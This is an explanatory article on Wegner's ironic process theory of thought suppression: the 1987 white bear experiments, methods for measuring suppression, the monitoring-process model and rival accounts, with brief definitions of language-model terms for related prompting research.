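# Ironic process theory and thought suppression: what happens when people, and language models, are told not to think of something

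## What is thought suppression, and how can it be measured?

Thought suppression is the deliberate attempt not to think of something. People may try not to think about food while dieting, a secret while with the person they are keeping it from, or a worry that keeps returning. The American psychologist Daniel Wegner began to study suppression experimentally in the 1980s, using a thought chosen to be trivial, a white bear. In 1994 he published ironic process theory, an explanation of why trying to suppress a thought can bring that thought to mind. The outcome is "ironic" because it is the opposite of the intended one. Psychologists have since applied the idea to sleep, dreams, mood, addiction and sport. In 2025 and 2026 researchers also gave language models, the programs behind chatbots, similar instructions not to think of something.

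To follow the instruction "do not think of a white bear", a person must remember what to avoid, which means thinking of a white bear. *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987), the paper that opened the field, split the task into two steps. The person first plans to suppress the thought, and then has to suppress every sign of it, including the plan. With most other prohibitions, remembering the rule helps a person follow it. A child can keep "don't touch the stove" firmly in mind without touching the stove.

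Checking whether suppression is working also brings the thought to mind, so the check is itself a lapse. Another difficulty is that suppression doesn't specify what to think about instead. Someone who wants to concentrate on a chess problem can look at it, but someone trying not to think of a white bear has to pick a replacement, such as a light switch, which may hold their attention for only a few seconds.

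Suppression is still logically possible, because people can know a thing without having it in mind, as they know their own address all afternoon without thinking of it. In the same way, a person can keep the instruction in memory while thinking about tomorrow's lunch. In practice, though, whenever the person loses track of the task and tries to recall it, they remember the instruction and so think of the bear. In 1994, Wegner went further and proposed a separate mental process that monitors for thoughts of the bear.

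Wegner took the white bear from Fyodor Dostoevsky, but he gave two accounts of its origin. In the 1987 paper, the young Dostoevsky dares his brother not to think of a white bear, and the boy is perplexed for a long while. Harvard University's *Thought Suppression*, Wegner's web page, instead cites Dostoevsky's *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* (1863), an account of his travels in western Europe. Scientific American's *What Do Polar Bears and Social Faux Pas Have in Common?* also traces the research to that book, and to its chapter on the French bourgeois. The passage doesn't mention a brother. In it, Dostoevsky argues that the slightest thought of getting something back spoils self-sacrifice. He compares trying to get rid of that thought to trying not to think of a polar bear: "the cursed thing will come to mind every minute". He concludes that nobody can do it by trying, and that selflessness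 must come of itself. The Harvard page reports a similar rate in the laboratory, where people thinking aloud mentioned the bear about once a minute.

### Suppression, repression, inattention and forgetting

Thought suppression is conscious throughout. The person picks the target (the thought, word or concept to avoid), intends to avoid it, and could name it if asked. This differs from Freud's idea of repression as popularly understood, in which a painful memory disappears from consciousness without the person deciding anything or knowing afterwards that it is gone.

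Wegner and Schneider (1989), in *Mental Control*, point out that Freud used "suppression" and "repression" interchangeably throughout his career and defined repression broadly, as keeping something out of consciousness. He came closest to separating the two in a footnote in *The Interpretation of Dreams*, where he remarked that "repressed" puts more stress on the tie to the unconscious. Later psychoanalysts concentrated on unconscious motives and erased memories, which made repression harder to study. Nobody can predict which thought an unconscious motive will affect, or when, so researchers have to look for traces afterwards. An experimenter studying suppression can choose which thought people suppress and when they start.

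Using a white bear also tests whether people struggle to suppress a thought that isn't distressing. Psychoanalytic explanations apply to thoughts that threaten or distress the person, but Wegner and colleagues observe that white bears pose no danger to people south of the Arctic Circle. If people have trouble keeping even this thought away, emotional pain cannot be the whole cause.

Suppression differs from plain inattention in having an aim. Most people are not thinking of a white bear at most moments of their lives, and this takes no effort. People usually suppress a thought by turning their attention to something else. Wegner and Schneider describe concentration and suppression as two sides of one act, since moving attention towards a television programme also moves it away from a broken romance. The act is suppression when the person's aim is to avoid thinking about the romance. They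 also note that a person who stops concentrating may drift for minutes without noticing, whereas a person who is suppressing tends to notice at once when the unwanted thought returns. People can therefore count their failures of suppression.

Forgetting is different again. In studies of directed forgetting, the experimenter tells people to forget certain material and later tests what they remember. Success there means a gap in memory. Successful suppression leaves memory as it was, and the person merely fails to call the thought up for a while. (Some later experiments do ask whether keeping a memory out of mind weakens it.)

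Before 1987, only scattered experiments were relevant to the conscious effort to suppress a thought. In studies from around 1940 by Donal McGranahan, and by Robert Sears and a colleague, people had to respond to words without naming colours. They often named colours anyway, even under threat of electric shock, though they knew only the category to avoid, not the particular thought. Gordon Logan reported in 1983 that people can stop an action midway, but that a simple thought seems to run to its end as long as whatever triggered it is still in view.

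### Counting thoughts nobody can see

The basic method is thinking aloud. In the 1987 experiments, after a practice period, each participant sat alone with a tape recorder for five minutes and said everything that came to mind, without having to explain or justify it. Two coders then counted the references to the bear in the recording. Participants can also report their thoughts in writing. In a study of depressed and non-depressed students, Wenzlaff, Wegner and Roper had people write down their thoughts for nine minutes and make a check mark in the margin each time the target thought came up.

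Coders can agree closely on what a person said without knowing what the person thought. Some thoughts pass too quickly to put into words, and some people would rather not admit a lapse. Wegner and colleagues mention an unpublished follow-up in which participants who had skipped the practice period reported fewer lapses. These participants were probably not yet comfortable saying everything out loud, rather than better at suppression. If so, the number of reported lapses partly measures candour.

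Thinking aloud may also change how well people suppress a thought. On the 1987 recordings, the bear nearly always came up when the participant had finished a sentence and fallen silent. While they were talking about something else, people could mostly keep the thought away, or at least keep from reporting it. Someone lying awake at night isn't talking, so thinking aloud could make suppression look easier than it is.

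Participants had to ring a bell on the table whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one, so the bell recorded some thoughts they didn't say aloud. In the first experiment, people who began by suppressing the thought averaged 1.6 spoken mentions and 6.1 rings in five minutes. A tape recorder alone would have missed most of the reported thoughts. The objection to the bell is that people have to watch for thoughts of the bear in order to ring it, and seeing it on the table keeps reminding them of the bear.

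Shackelford, Wegner and Schneider tried to rule out an influence of the bell with three groups of ten people, one using bell and speech, one speech alone and one the bell alone. They tested this indirectly, by looking for a correlation between periods. In the original experiment, people who began by thinking about the bear and reported it often in one period also reported it often in the other, but people who began by suppressing showed no such correlation. It was also absent in all three new groups, so the researchers concluded that the bell had no special influence. The evidence is thin because a moderate correlation can easily go undetected in a group of ten, and the follow-up had no group that began by thinking about the bear for comparison.

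A study by Chandler and Wegner, which Wegner and Schneider describe, does better by using participants' choice of topic as a proxy for the thought, instead of the bell and reports of bear thoughts. Participants talked freely about any of five topics on a page, some close to white bears ("iceberg") and some remote from them ("gym shorts"). Those who first suppressed the bear and then had to think of it talked more about the bear-related topics than those who had to think of it from the start.

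Other measures test accessibility without asking people about their thoughts. Accessibility is how readily a concept comes to mind or influences a response, whether or not the person reports it. Many of these measures rely on reaction times. In one common form, participants see words in coloured ink on a screen and name the colour as fast as possible. People read words automatically, so a word whose meaning is already active in the mind interferes with naming the colour and slows the answer. If "bear" slows a person more than "chair" does, the concept of a bear was probably already active. Participants find it hard to fake a difference of a few hundredths of a second.

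A reaction time cannot show whether the person was conscious of a bear. A concept can be accessible without becoming a thought, and an answer can be slow for other reasons, such as the emotional charge of a word or the experimenter having said it five minutes earlier. The distinction matters because the two kinds of measure give different results. Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing for Any Occasion*, acknowledges that the return of a thought during suppression appears only sporadically when people report what they are thinking, but readily in measures that detect automatic signs of it. An experiment that finds "bear" to be more accessible has therefore not shown that people think of bears more often, though summaries of this research sometimes treat the two findings as the same.

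### Immediate enhancement and rebound

Someone trying not to think of a bear might still think of it six times, but that could be fewer than if they hadn't tried. Showing that suppression backfires therefore requires a comparison with people who aren't suppressing. Suppression can backfire in two ways. In immediate enhancement, people have the target thought more often while suppressing it than a comparison group that isn't suppressing. In rebound, they have it more often after they stop suppressing than people who never suppressed it. Reviewers still sort the findings this way, as in *Backfired?* (2022), a review in the *Journal of Psychological Science*.

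The figures below are invented, and serve only to show which numbers to compare.

| Group (invented data) | First five minutes | Bear thoughts | Second five minutes | Bear thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressors | "Do not think of a white bear" | 6 | "Think of a white bear" | 20 |
| Free thinkers | "Think of anything, a white bear included" | 4 | (not tested) | – |
| Concentrators | "Think of a white bear" | 15 | (not tested) | – |
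| Late starters | An unrelated task | (not counted) | "Think of a white bear" | 14 |

The test for immediate enhancement compares the suppressors' first period with the free thinkers' first period. In the invented data, the suppressors' count is six and the free thinkers' is four, so the effect is present. The test for rebound compares the suppressors in their second period with the late starters, who have the same task at the same point in the session but have never suppressed. The counts are twenty and fourteen, a rebound of six. The free thinkers can't be the comparison group for rebound because nobody has asked them to dwell on the bear. Comparing the suppressors' own two periods wouldn't isolate rebound either, because most of the rise from six to twenty comes from the change in instruction from "don't" to "do".

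The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. Compared with the concentrators, the suppressors show no enhancement in the first period, with six thoughts against the concentrators' fifteen. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Wang and colleagues (2020), defines the ironic effect by comparison with people who deliberately concentrate on the thought. This is a much stricter test than comparison with the free thinkers, so a study can pass one test and fail the other. The 1987 experiments likewise measured rebound against people who had thought about the bear from the start. This leaves a small mismatch in timing, which a comparison with the late starters would remove.

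The comparison group must also have heard the target mentioned. People who have heard nothing about bears will report roughly no thoughts of them, so almost any instruction containing the word would seem to backfire. The free thinkers avoid this problem because their instruction mentions the bear too. Such a group is a mention control. Its members hear the target named but are not forbidden to think of it, so any remaining difference comes from the prohibition and not from the word.

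In the second period, an experimenter can ask people to think of the bear, as in the table, or can merely lift the ban. Wegner notes that rebound is mainly evident when people stop trying to suppress a thought or when someone encourages them to revisit it. These are different situations, and a dieter who walks past a bakery is arguably closer to being encouraged to revisit the thought than to giving up suppression.

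### Terms for language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its input is called the prompt, and prompted suppression means telling the model in the prompt not to mention or think about a target. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a next-token probability for every token it knows, which is how likely that token is to come next. An experimenter can therefore look up the probability of "bear" even when the model writes something else. The computation passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes in numbers from the layer below and passes new ones up. These internal numbers are the model's activations. Within a layer, an attention head weights the tokens so far and carries information from the heavily weighted ones to the position the model is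 working on, for example from "bear" in the prompt to the word about to be written. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to tell whether a concept is represented there. It can detect a trace of "bear" even if the model never writes the word, but this does not by itself establish that the trace affects what the model writes.

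## What did the white bear experiments of 1987 find?

Wegner and colleagues expected people to find a thought hard to suppress, and suspected that it would come back strongly once they stopped trying. Their suspicion came from self-control outside the laboratory, where dieting seemed to lead to overeating and people who had given up an addictive habit could relapse after one small slip. Irving Janis had also reported in 1958 that people inclined to avoid thinking about their upcoming surgery later reacted to it more anxiously. These observations don't show that avoiding a thought causes the later trouble. The patients who avoided thinking about surgery, for example, may have been more frightened to begin with. Wegner and colleagues instead chose at random who would suppress a thought first.

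### Two orders of the same two tasks

The first experiment had 34 participants, 20 women and 14 men, all students at Trinity University in Texas who took part for extra course credit. Each student did two five-minute tasks, during which they thought aloud and rang a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. In the suppression task they had to try not to think of a white bear, and in the other, which Wegner and colleagues call expression, they had to try to think of one. Seventeen students did the suppression task first (the suppress-first group), and the other seventeen did the expression task first (the express-first group).

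The coders counted three signs of the thought: a bell ring with a spoken mention, a ring alone, and a mention alone. The table gives the average for each, along with the totals.

| Group and task | Ring with mention | Ring alone | Mention alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress-first, expressing (second period) | 8.00 | 7.71 | 6.35 | 22.06 |
| Express-first, expressing (first period) | 6.96 | 4.86 | 4.56 | 16.38 |
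| Suppress-first, suppressing (first period) | 1.36 | 4.71 | 0.23 | 6.30 |
| Express-first, suppressing (second period) | 2.75 | 4.09 | 0.43 | 7.27 |

Across the two groups, the students gave an average of 6.8 signs of the thought when they were suppressing it and 19.2 when they were expressing it. They could therefore largely follow the instruction, although they still reported thinking of the bear more than once a minute.

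Students who had just spent five minutes suppressing thoughts of the bear gave about 22.1 signs of it when told to think about it, roughly a third more than the 16.4 or so from students who had not suppressed it first. This difference is the rebound. The order of the tasks made no reliable difference to the number of signs during suppression (6.3 against 7.3).

Wegner and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which calculates F, the ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation among people. They used the square roots of the counts because the raw counts varied much more in some conditions than in others. The gap during expression gave F(1, 32) = 5.05, the gap during suppression gave an F below 1, and the test of whether order affected the two tasks differently gave F(1, 32) = 4.79. With 34 people, F has to exceed about 4.15 to pass the usual 5 per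 cent threshold, so the rebound passed it narrowly.

Half of the rebound came from bell rings without a spoken mention, which no listener can check. The other half came from spoken mentions, so participants ringing the bell more readily can't explain the whole rebound.

The suppress-first group did their expressing later, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. Boredom should have lowered their count, but practice at thinking aloud may have raised it. The minute-by-minute counts help a little, because rings per minute rose over the five minutes only when the suppress-first group was expressing, and fell in the other three periods. This difference in trend was reliable (F(1, 31) = 7.02, p < .02). If these students had merely started the period with the bear fresh in mind, we would expect their count to start high and then drop.

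Wegner and colleagues also drew evidence from the correlations between the two periods. In the express-first group the correlation was .55 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), as expected if some people think of bears, or ring bells, more than others do. In the suppress-first group it was –.10. Wegner and colleagues took this to mean that people who had suppressed the bear successfully were readier to think of it later, which offset the usual consistency between periods.

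In their closing discussion, Wegner and colleagues went further and suggested that the people who suppress most successfully may end up the most prone to obsession. The near-zero correlation doesn't support that, since the people with the fewest lapses did not go on to think of the bear noticeably more than the rest. With only seventeen people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about –.55 and .40. Wegner and colleagues report that the two groups' correlations differed at p < .01, but the standard two-sided test for comparing two correlations gives p of about .06 with groups of this size.

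### Negative cuing

To explain the rebound, Wegner and colleagues looked at how people distract themselves. On the tapes, many students found the task difficult or puzzling from the start, and many soon told themselves to think of something else. Wegner and colleagues call the instruction not to think of a white bear a negative cue, because it names something to avoid but nothing to think about instead.

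Each replacement thought soon becomes dull, so someone told only what not to think about may go through many of them in five minutes. Wenzlaff, a psychologist at the University of Texas who worked on suppression with Wegner, says people typically mention features of the room, plans for upcoming activities and memories of recent events during the task.

The explanation of the rebound is that each of these replacements becomes faintly linked to the bear, because the person turns to it for not being the bear. Wegner and colleagues wrote that everything in the room takes on "a slight degree of not white bearness". The person isn't trying to learn these links and may not be aware of them. Each is probably too weak to bring the bear to mind often by itself. But the person then has to think about the bear in the same room, with the same things in view and the same recent thoughts in memory. Together,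 these slight reminders make it easier to keep thinking about the bear.

People told to think about the bear from the start form no such links. They talk about things they already associate with bears, such as zoos, the North Pole and big black noses. They have no reason to look round the room for other topics, since that would count as failing at the task.

This account predicts that if people turn to one replacement every time instead of many, only that replacement should become linked to the bear, and the rebound should shrink. Suppression need not become easier, because a single replacement may be as dull as a light switch. The account also predicts that a change of setting should weaken the rebound, because a person who suppresses a thought in one room and then moves to another leaves most of the reminders behind. Wegner and colleagues suggest that this may be why people sometimes feel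 relief from old worries when they travel, but they did not test the idea in 1987.

### The red Volkswagen

Wegner and colleagues tested a single replacement thought in their second experiment. They recruited students from Trinity University and San Antonio College and analysed 49 of them, after dropping five whose recordings were hard to hear. As before, one group suppressed first and one expressed first. A third group also suppressed first, but was told to try to think of a red Volkswagen if they happened to think of a white bear. This is focused distraction, in which a person turns to one chosen substitute whenever the unwanted thought appears. The experimenter didn't mention the car again.

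The coders now also timed how long each student talked about the bear. These are the averages for the five minutes of expression.

| Group | Students | Signs of the thought | Seconds spent on the bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express-first | 15 | 15.47 | 64.87 |
| Suppress-first | 17 | 34.05 | 115.53 |
| Suppress-first with red Volkswagen | 17 | 21.00 | 65.18 |

The rebound appeared again and was much larger. The suppress-first group showed more than twice as many signs of the thought as the express-first group, and talked about the bear for nearly two minutes out of five. The Volkswagen group showed reliably fewer signs than the students who had suppressed without a substitute. The overall difference across the three groups was significant for the number of signs (F(2, 46) = 4.62, p < .02) but fell just short of the usual threshold for time spent on the bear (F(2, 46) = 3.01, p < .06).

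The substitute reduced the rebound, but it is less clear whether it removed it altogether. The Volkswagen group and the express-first group spent almost the same amount of time on the thought. The Volkswagen group was still 5.5 ahead on signs of the thought, which Wegner and colleagues do not report as a reliable difference. But the rebound in the first experiment was a gap of 5.7, and groups of 15 and 17 can easily miss a difference of that size.

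Thinking of the car did not reliably help people while they were still suppressing. The Volkswagen group averaged 5.94 signs of thinking about the bear in those five minutes. Across all three groups, students spent about 1.4 seconds on the bear each time during suppression, whereas the Volkswagen group spent about seven seconds on the car each time they mentioned it. Wegner and colleagues concluded from the longer time spent on the car that the students took the substitute seriously.

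The same timings raise a problem for negative cuing. On average, the Volkswagen group mentioned the car three times, talked about it for 21 seconds, and talked about the bear for another nine. They spent the remaining four and a half minutes silent or talking about other things. Some may have been silently thinking of the car. But if they were mostly thinking about the room and their plans, as other suppressors do, those thoughts should also have become linked to the bear, and the rebound should have been close to full size.

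One of the correlations didn't fit either. According to the negative-cuing account, students who turned to the car more often should have thought of the bear less afterwards. After allowing for how often each student had thought of the bear during suppression, Wegner and colleagues instead found a positive correlation of .33 between mentions of the car and later thoughts of the bear, though it wasn't statistically reliable. They say they can't tell whether it counts against their explanation or comes from the small sample.

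### Was it a rebound, or a talkative group?

In the second experiment, the suppress-first group also reported more thoughts of the bear during suppression, about twice the express-first group's 4.13. This had not happened in the first experiment, and Wegner and colleagues say they don't know why it happened here. They acknowledge that this group may simply have been more inclined to report its thoughts. Its counts were about double those of the express-first group in both periods, and a general readiness to ring the bell would produce that pattern even without a rebound.

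In the first experiment, Wegner and colleagues analyzed both periods together. A similar analysis of the second could have tested whether the gap between the groups widened after suppression, but the spread of scores differed too much between conditions for it to be valid, even after they took square roots. They instead compared the groups in each period separately.

They still give two reasons to believe in the rebound. The suppress-first group did not spend more time on the bear than the express-first group during suppression (7.7 seconds against 9.1), but it tended to spend more during expression. The correlations between periods also repeated the earlier pattern, at .50 in the express-first group and .23 in the suppress-first group, though the two did not differ reliably. The correlation in the Volkswagen group was .55, as if those students had never suppressed the bear.

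The argument from timing is the better of the two because it doesn't depend on students' willingness to ring a bell. It still depends on what they chose to say aloud, though, and the result was marginal. The first experiment is therefore cleaner evidence for a rebound, even though its effect was smaller. The suppress-first group received the same instructions in both experiments, but its average during expression was 22 signs in the first and 34 in the second, while the express-first group's average hardly changed. With 17 people in a group, the 1987 results are weak evidence of how large the rebound is.

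### Reactance and self-perception

Wegner and colleagues considered two existing theories that might explain the rebound without negative cuing. One was reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's idea that people feel an urge to restore a freedom that an order or prohibition has taken away. On this account, the ban makes thoughts of the bear attractive, and people indulge in them once it is lifted.

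Wegner and colleagues reply that an order to think of a bear also restricts freedom. The express-first group should therefore have resented that order and welcomed the chance to avoid the bear in the second period. While suppressing, they should have had fewer bear thoughts than the suppress-first group, by about as much as the rebound. In the first experiment, they had slightly more.

This reply doesn't apply to the second experiment, where the express-first group reported far fewer bear thoughts while suppressing. In proportion, the difference was about as large as the rebound, as reactance predicts. Wegner and colleagues do not return to reactance when they discuss this result. The red Volkswagen result is harder for reactance to explain, because the students given the car to think about were under the same ban as the other suppressors but rebounded less. However, having something they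 were allowed to think about may have made the ban feel less restrictive. Later experiments tested reactance more directly.

The other theory, Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, holds that people infer their attitudes from watching what they do. A student who keeps thinking of the bear despite the ban may conclude that they enjoy thinking about bears, and do it more once they are allowed to. If so, the students with the most lapses during suppression should have thought of the bear most afterwards. The correlation between the two was –.10 in the first experiment, which does not support this prediction, and .23 in the second, which is in the predicted direction. Samples this small can't rule out a moderate link, so the evidence against self-perception is weak.

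### What was missing from the design

Wegner and colleagues write that suppression produces preoccupation immediately as well as later. Their evidence for the immediate effect is that people told to avoid the bear still reported it more than once a minute, which shows that suppression was incomplete. Neither experiment could test for immediate enhancement, because everyone was either suppressing the bear or deliberately thinking about it, and no group was free to think about anything. The express-first group can't serve as the missing comparison, because these students had already talked about the bear for five minutes before suppressing it and may have tired of it. The experiments also didn't test suppression under mental load, which is anything that takes up attention, such as holding a number in memory, so they can't show whether a busy mind makes the unwanted thought more frequent, as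 Wegner later claimed.

The choice of a free-thinking group matters because telling people to think of the bear raises the count by itself. In *Summoning white bears or letting them free*, Rassin, Muris and colleagues (2005) told people, during the periods without suppression, either to think about white bears or to think of anything, white bears included. Only the instruction to think about white bears increased the number of bear thoughts.

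In *An experimental investigation of thought suppression*, Clark, Ball and Pape had participants listen to a story on tape and then think aloud for two periods. In the first period, one group had to avoid thinking about the tape, another could think about anything, and a third could think about anything including the tape. The suppressors reported fewer thoughts of the tape than the others, so there was no immediate enhancement. In the second period, all three groups could think about anything, and those who had suppressed now thought about the tape more than those who hadn't. This is better evidence for a rebound than the 1987 experiments provide, because all three groups had the same free instruction at the same point in the session, and the third group controlled for the effect of mentioning the tape.

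Wegner and colleagues thought that suppression might help to cause obsessions through a cycle. A person suppresses a thought, perhaps only on a whim, and succeeds for a while. Then a reminder sets off a rebound. The person is alarmed to notice how absorbed they have become and suppresses the thought again with more effort, which leads to another rebound. Whether the rebound appears under a free instruction also matters for this proposal, because in ordinary life nobody orders people to think about what they have just been suppressing. Wegner and colleagues left open whether the effects extend to thoughts other than white bears, and whether people suppress thoughts in this way when no experimenter has asked them to.

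Merckelbach, Muris and colleagues (1991), in *Rebound Effects of Thought Suppression*, therefore repeated the white bear task with a milder second instruction, telling people that they might think of a white bear but didn't have to. Bear thoughts were then no more frequent after suppression, and they did not become more frequent as the period went on. In a further experiment, people who had suppressed the bear successfully reported fewer thoughts of it afterwards than people who had struggled, whereas Wegner and colleagues had suggested the opposite. Merckelbach and colleagues doubted that the rebound could model how obsessions begin. They thought the immediate effects of suppression might be more relevant, because people who suppressed first showed a lasting increase in small electrical changes in the skin that go with thinking. However, these changes don't measure how many thoughts people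 had, so they don't establish immediate enhancement either.

Clark and colleagues found a rebound under a free instruction, but Merckelbach and colleagues did not. The studies used different targets, and a story that people have just heard gives them more to come back to than the words "white bear". *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* reports that earlier meta-analyses had consistently detected the rebound.

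## How does Wegner's 1994 model explain the failures, and what are the rival explanations?

Negative cuing, the explanation that Wegner and colleagues gave in 1987, covers why people think of the bear after they stop suppressing it, but not why they think of it while they are still trying not to. In particular, it can't explain the first lapse, which comes before any replacement thought has had time to become a reminder. To explain these lapses, Wegner proposed in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) that every attempt to control one's own mind starts two mental searches. The operating process searches for thoughts that fit the intended state of mind, and the monitoring process searches for thoughts that don't. The monitoring process tests whether the operating process is needed, but its search can also bring the unwanted thoughts to mind.

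### The operating process and the monitoring process

People experience the operating process as the effort of controlling their thoughts. In *Why the Mind Wanders*, a later restatement of the model, Wegner uses the example of someone who decides to attend to the full stop at the end of a sentence. The operating process finds the full stop and then keeps the person looking at it, which takes effort. When the aim is suppression, the process searches for distractions, so someone trying not to think of the white bear might turn to the view from the window. This search is conscious and takes up attention, so anything else that needs attention can interrupt it.

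The monitoring process searches for signs of failure. For the person looking at the full stop, a sign could be anything else, such as a noise in the next room or a thought of lunch, but for the person suppressing a thought, it is the thought itself. Wegner describes this search as unconscious and fairly undemanding. It covers material from memory and the senses that has not yet become conscious, and it restarts the operating process when it finds a sign of failure. It runs for as long as the person intends to stay in control, even while the operating process is interrupted.

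Wegner's model resembles older theories of control systems, in which one unit acts and another tests the result. In a heating system, the boiler warms the room and the thermostat checks the temperature. Checking the temperature doesn't change it, but in Wegner's model, searching for a thought makes that thought more accessible, much as hearing it mentioned would.

The operating process likewise makes distractions more accessible. When it has enough attention, it fills the mind with distractions, and the unwanted thought seldom comes to mind. Mental load weakens the operating process but leaves the monitoring process running, so the unwanted thought is more likely to come to mind. *When the Antidote is the Poison* lists stress, distraction and time pressure as examples of this load.

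### A guest at dinner

Suppose a guest has heard that the host is getting divorced, decides not to mention it, and tries not to think about it at all.

The guest has nothing else to attend to. The operating process looks for other topics and settles on the host's garden, while the monitoring process searches for anything to do with the divorce. When the host remarks that the house feels large these days, the guest begins to remember why. The monitoring process detects this and restarts the operating process, and the guest asks whether the garden is large too. The divorce comes close to consciousness, but the guest has enough free attention to find something else to say.

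Now suppose the guest is also trying to follow a second conversation and remember the names of four people they have just met. The host makes the same remark, and the monitoring process detects the divorce as before, but the guest has too little attention left to find another topic. The divorce is the most accessible topic, partly because the monitoring process has been searching for it all evening, so the guest asks who is going to keep the house.

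The monitoring process runs only while a person intends to stay in control. A guest who decides that the divorce is a good topic has given up control, so the monitoring should end and the divorce should gradually stop coming to mind so easily. The busy guest still intends to avoid the subject, so the monitoring process continues without an effective operating process to correct it.

Practice may also end the monitoring process. In *Strength of Will*, Smart and Wegner (1996) suspect that this happens once the operating process has become so automatic that distractions no longer disturb it. A guest who has avoided the subject at dinner every week for years should then be able to avoid it even in a crowded room.

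If monitoring ends when people stop trying to suppress a thought, it can't by itself explain why the thought rebounds afterward. The thought would have to stay accessible for a while after monitoring ended, or people would have to keep monitoring without meaning to. Negative cuing can explain the rebound, because reminders in the room outlast the attempt to suppress. The 1994 model therefore mostly adds to the 1987 account rather than replacing it, by explaining lapses during suppression and predicting that mental load will increase them.

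### Why control backfires instead of merely failing

Wegner predicts that a busy guest who is trying not to think about the divorce will think about it more often than an equally busy guest who isn't trying to avoid it, because only the first guest is searching for the thought. If mental load only stopped people from controlling their thoughts, both guests would think about the divorce equally often.

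Suppose, using invented numbers, that a guest who isn't trying to avoid the subject of the divorce thinks of it four times in an evening. In a guest who is trying, the monitoring process adds three thoughts and the operating process prevents six, which leaves one. If load disables the operating process completely, the count rises to seven. If the operating process can still prevent four thoughts, the count is three, which is more than when the guest is relaxed but fewer than for the guest who isn't trying.

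The model therefore predicts a reversal only when load weakens the operating process enough. Wegner's theory has no equations, so it doesn't specify how much the monitoring process adds to a thought's accessibility or how much load is needed for a reversal. In *Ironic processes of mental control*, he wrote only that the monitoring process "may supersede" the operating process when capacity is low.

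Wegner also applied the model to other attempts at mental control, since nothing in this argument is specific to suppression. Someone trying to concentrate monitors for everything except the object of concentration. One of Wegner's students was looking over a few last things just before an exam and failed to concentrate on them, but he heard the conversations on either side of him extremely well.

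Wegner admits that in some older studies of concentration, distraction may simply have made people forget which material to ignore. But forgetting should at most make relevant and irrelevant words equally accessible. In *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993), he and two colleagues found that irrelevant words became more accessible than relevant ones when people tried to concentrate under heavy mental load.

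In a mood experiment from the same paper, people recalled a happy or sad event while trying to improve or worsen their mood. Those with nothing else to do succeeded. Those who were also rehearsing a nine-digit number reported that their mood had changed in the opposite direction.

A person trying to fall asleep might look for restful thoughts while monitoring for signs of still being awake. If a worry takes up the attention required to find restful thoughts, the monitoring continues and should make the person more wakeful.

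Wegner expects suppression to backfire more readily than concentration because the monitoring process searches for one specific thing during suppression. During concentration, it searches for an almost unlimited range of things, each of which becomes only slightly more accessible.

Smart and Wegner cite a 1970 study of smokers by McFall as evidence that monitoring for something can make it more frequent. Smokers who counted their cigarettes began to smoke more, and those who counted the times they thought about smoking but didn't smoke began to smoke less. But the smokers counted deliberately, whereas the monitoring process in Wegner's model is unconscious, so McFall's result is more relevant to the objection to the bell in the white bear experiments.

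### Repeated priming and unfinished goals

*Taming the white bear* (Wallaert, Ward and Mann, 2023) reviews several rival explanations of the rebound. The simplest is repeated priming, which the paper traces to a 1994 paper by Macrae and colleagues. Each time the unwanted thought comes up during suppression, it becomes a little more accessible, and these small increases add up.

On this account, the rebound should be largest in the people who lapsed most, and it should fade with time. The prohibition itself should not matter, so people who think of the target equally often for another reason should find it just as accessible afterwards. The first white bear experiment showed no link between lapses and later thoughts of the bear, but its groups were small.

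Martin, Tesser and McIntosh argued in 1993 that the thought stays accessible because people keep thinking about goals they have not reached. Suppression is such a goal, and it is hard to finish because another lapse could come at any moment. If this is right, the thought should return mainly in people who feel they failed or were interrupted, and much less in people who believe they succeeded.

Merckelbach and colleagues found that people who suppressed thoughts of the bear successfully thought of it less afterwards. This fits the unfinished-goal explanation, but it also fits repeated priming, because these people had fewer lapses to prime them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by taking people with equal numbers of lapses and telling a random half that they had done very well. This praise should shrink the rebound if an unfinished goal causes it, but make no difference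 if priming does.

### "I must want to think of this"

Nira Liberman and Jens Förster proposed in 2000 that people misinterpret the difficulty of suppressing a thought. Someone expects it to be easy not to think of white bears, finds it hard, and infers that they must want to think of them. The inference creates a real motivation to think of them, which makes the thought come to mind more easily. The idea comes from Bem's self-perception theory, which Wegner and colleagues had considered in 1987, but here the effect depends on how people explain the difficulty, not just on how many lapses they have.

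The inference account makes two predictions. First, if people can blame the difficulty on something other than their own wishes, they have no reason to infer a motive, so the rebound should disappear. Second, if the rebound comes from an unmet wish, expressing the thought should satisfy it and make the thought less accessible. Repeated priming predicts the opposite, because expressing a thought means thinking of it again. *A motivational model of post-suppressional rebound* reports support for both of the inference account's predictions.

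In 2001 Förster and Liberman also reported that people who believed suppression was difficult did not show the usual increase in accessibility. Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth adapted Förster and Liberman's method in *Suppressing thoughts of evaluation while being evaluated* (2014) to study lapses during suppression. They asked 30 undergraduates to avoid all thoughts of evaluation for five minutes and mark each lapse on paper. They told some students that any difficulty came from wanting to think about evaluation, and told the others that it came from being in an evaluative situation. The first group averaged 9.00 lapses and the second 5.06 (p = .03).

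Every student in this experiment heard one of the two explanations, so the experiment alone can't show which of them changed the number of lapses. An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that blaming the situation reduced lapses to about the level of people who weren't suppressing at all. In that earlier experiment, students who suppressed thoughts of evaluation without hearing any explanation averaged 9.47 lapses, while a mention control group, who weren't suppressing, averaged 4.82 such thoughts. The comparison is loose because it spans two experiments with about fifteen students in each group.

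Reluctance to admit lapses probably didn't cause the result, because it should have lowered the count among the students who had heard that lapses revealed a wish, and they reported the most. But Wegner's model could explain the result in another way, because students who worry about what their lapses reveal have less attention left for finding distractions.

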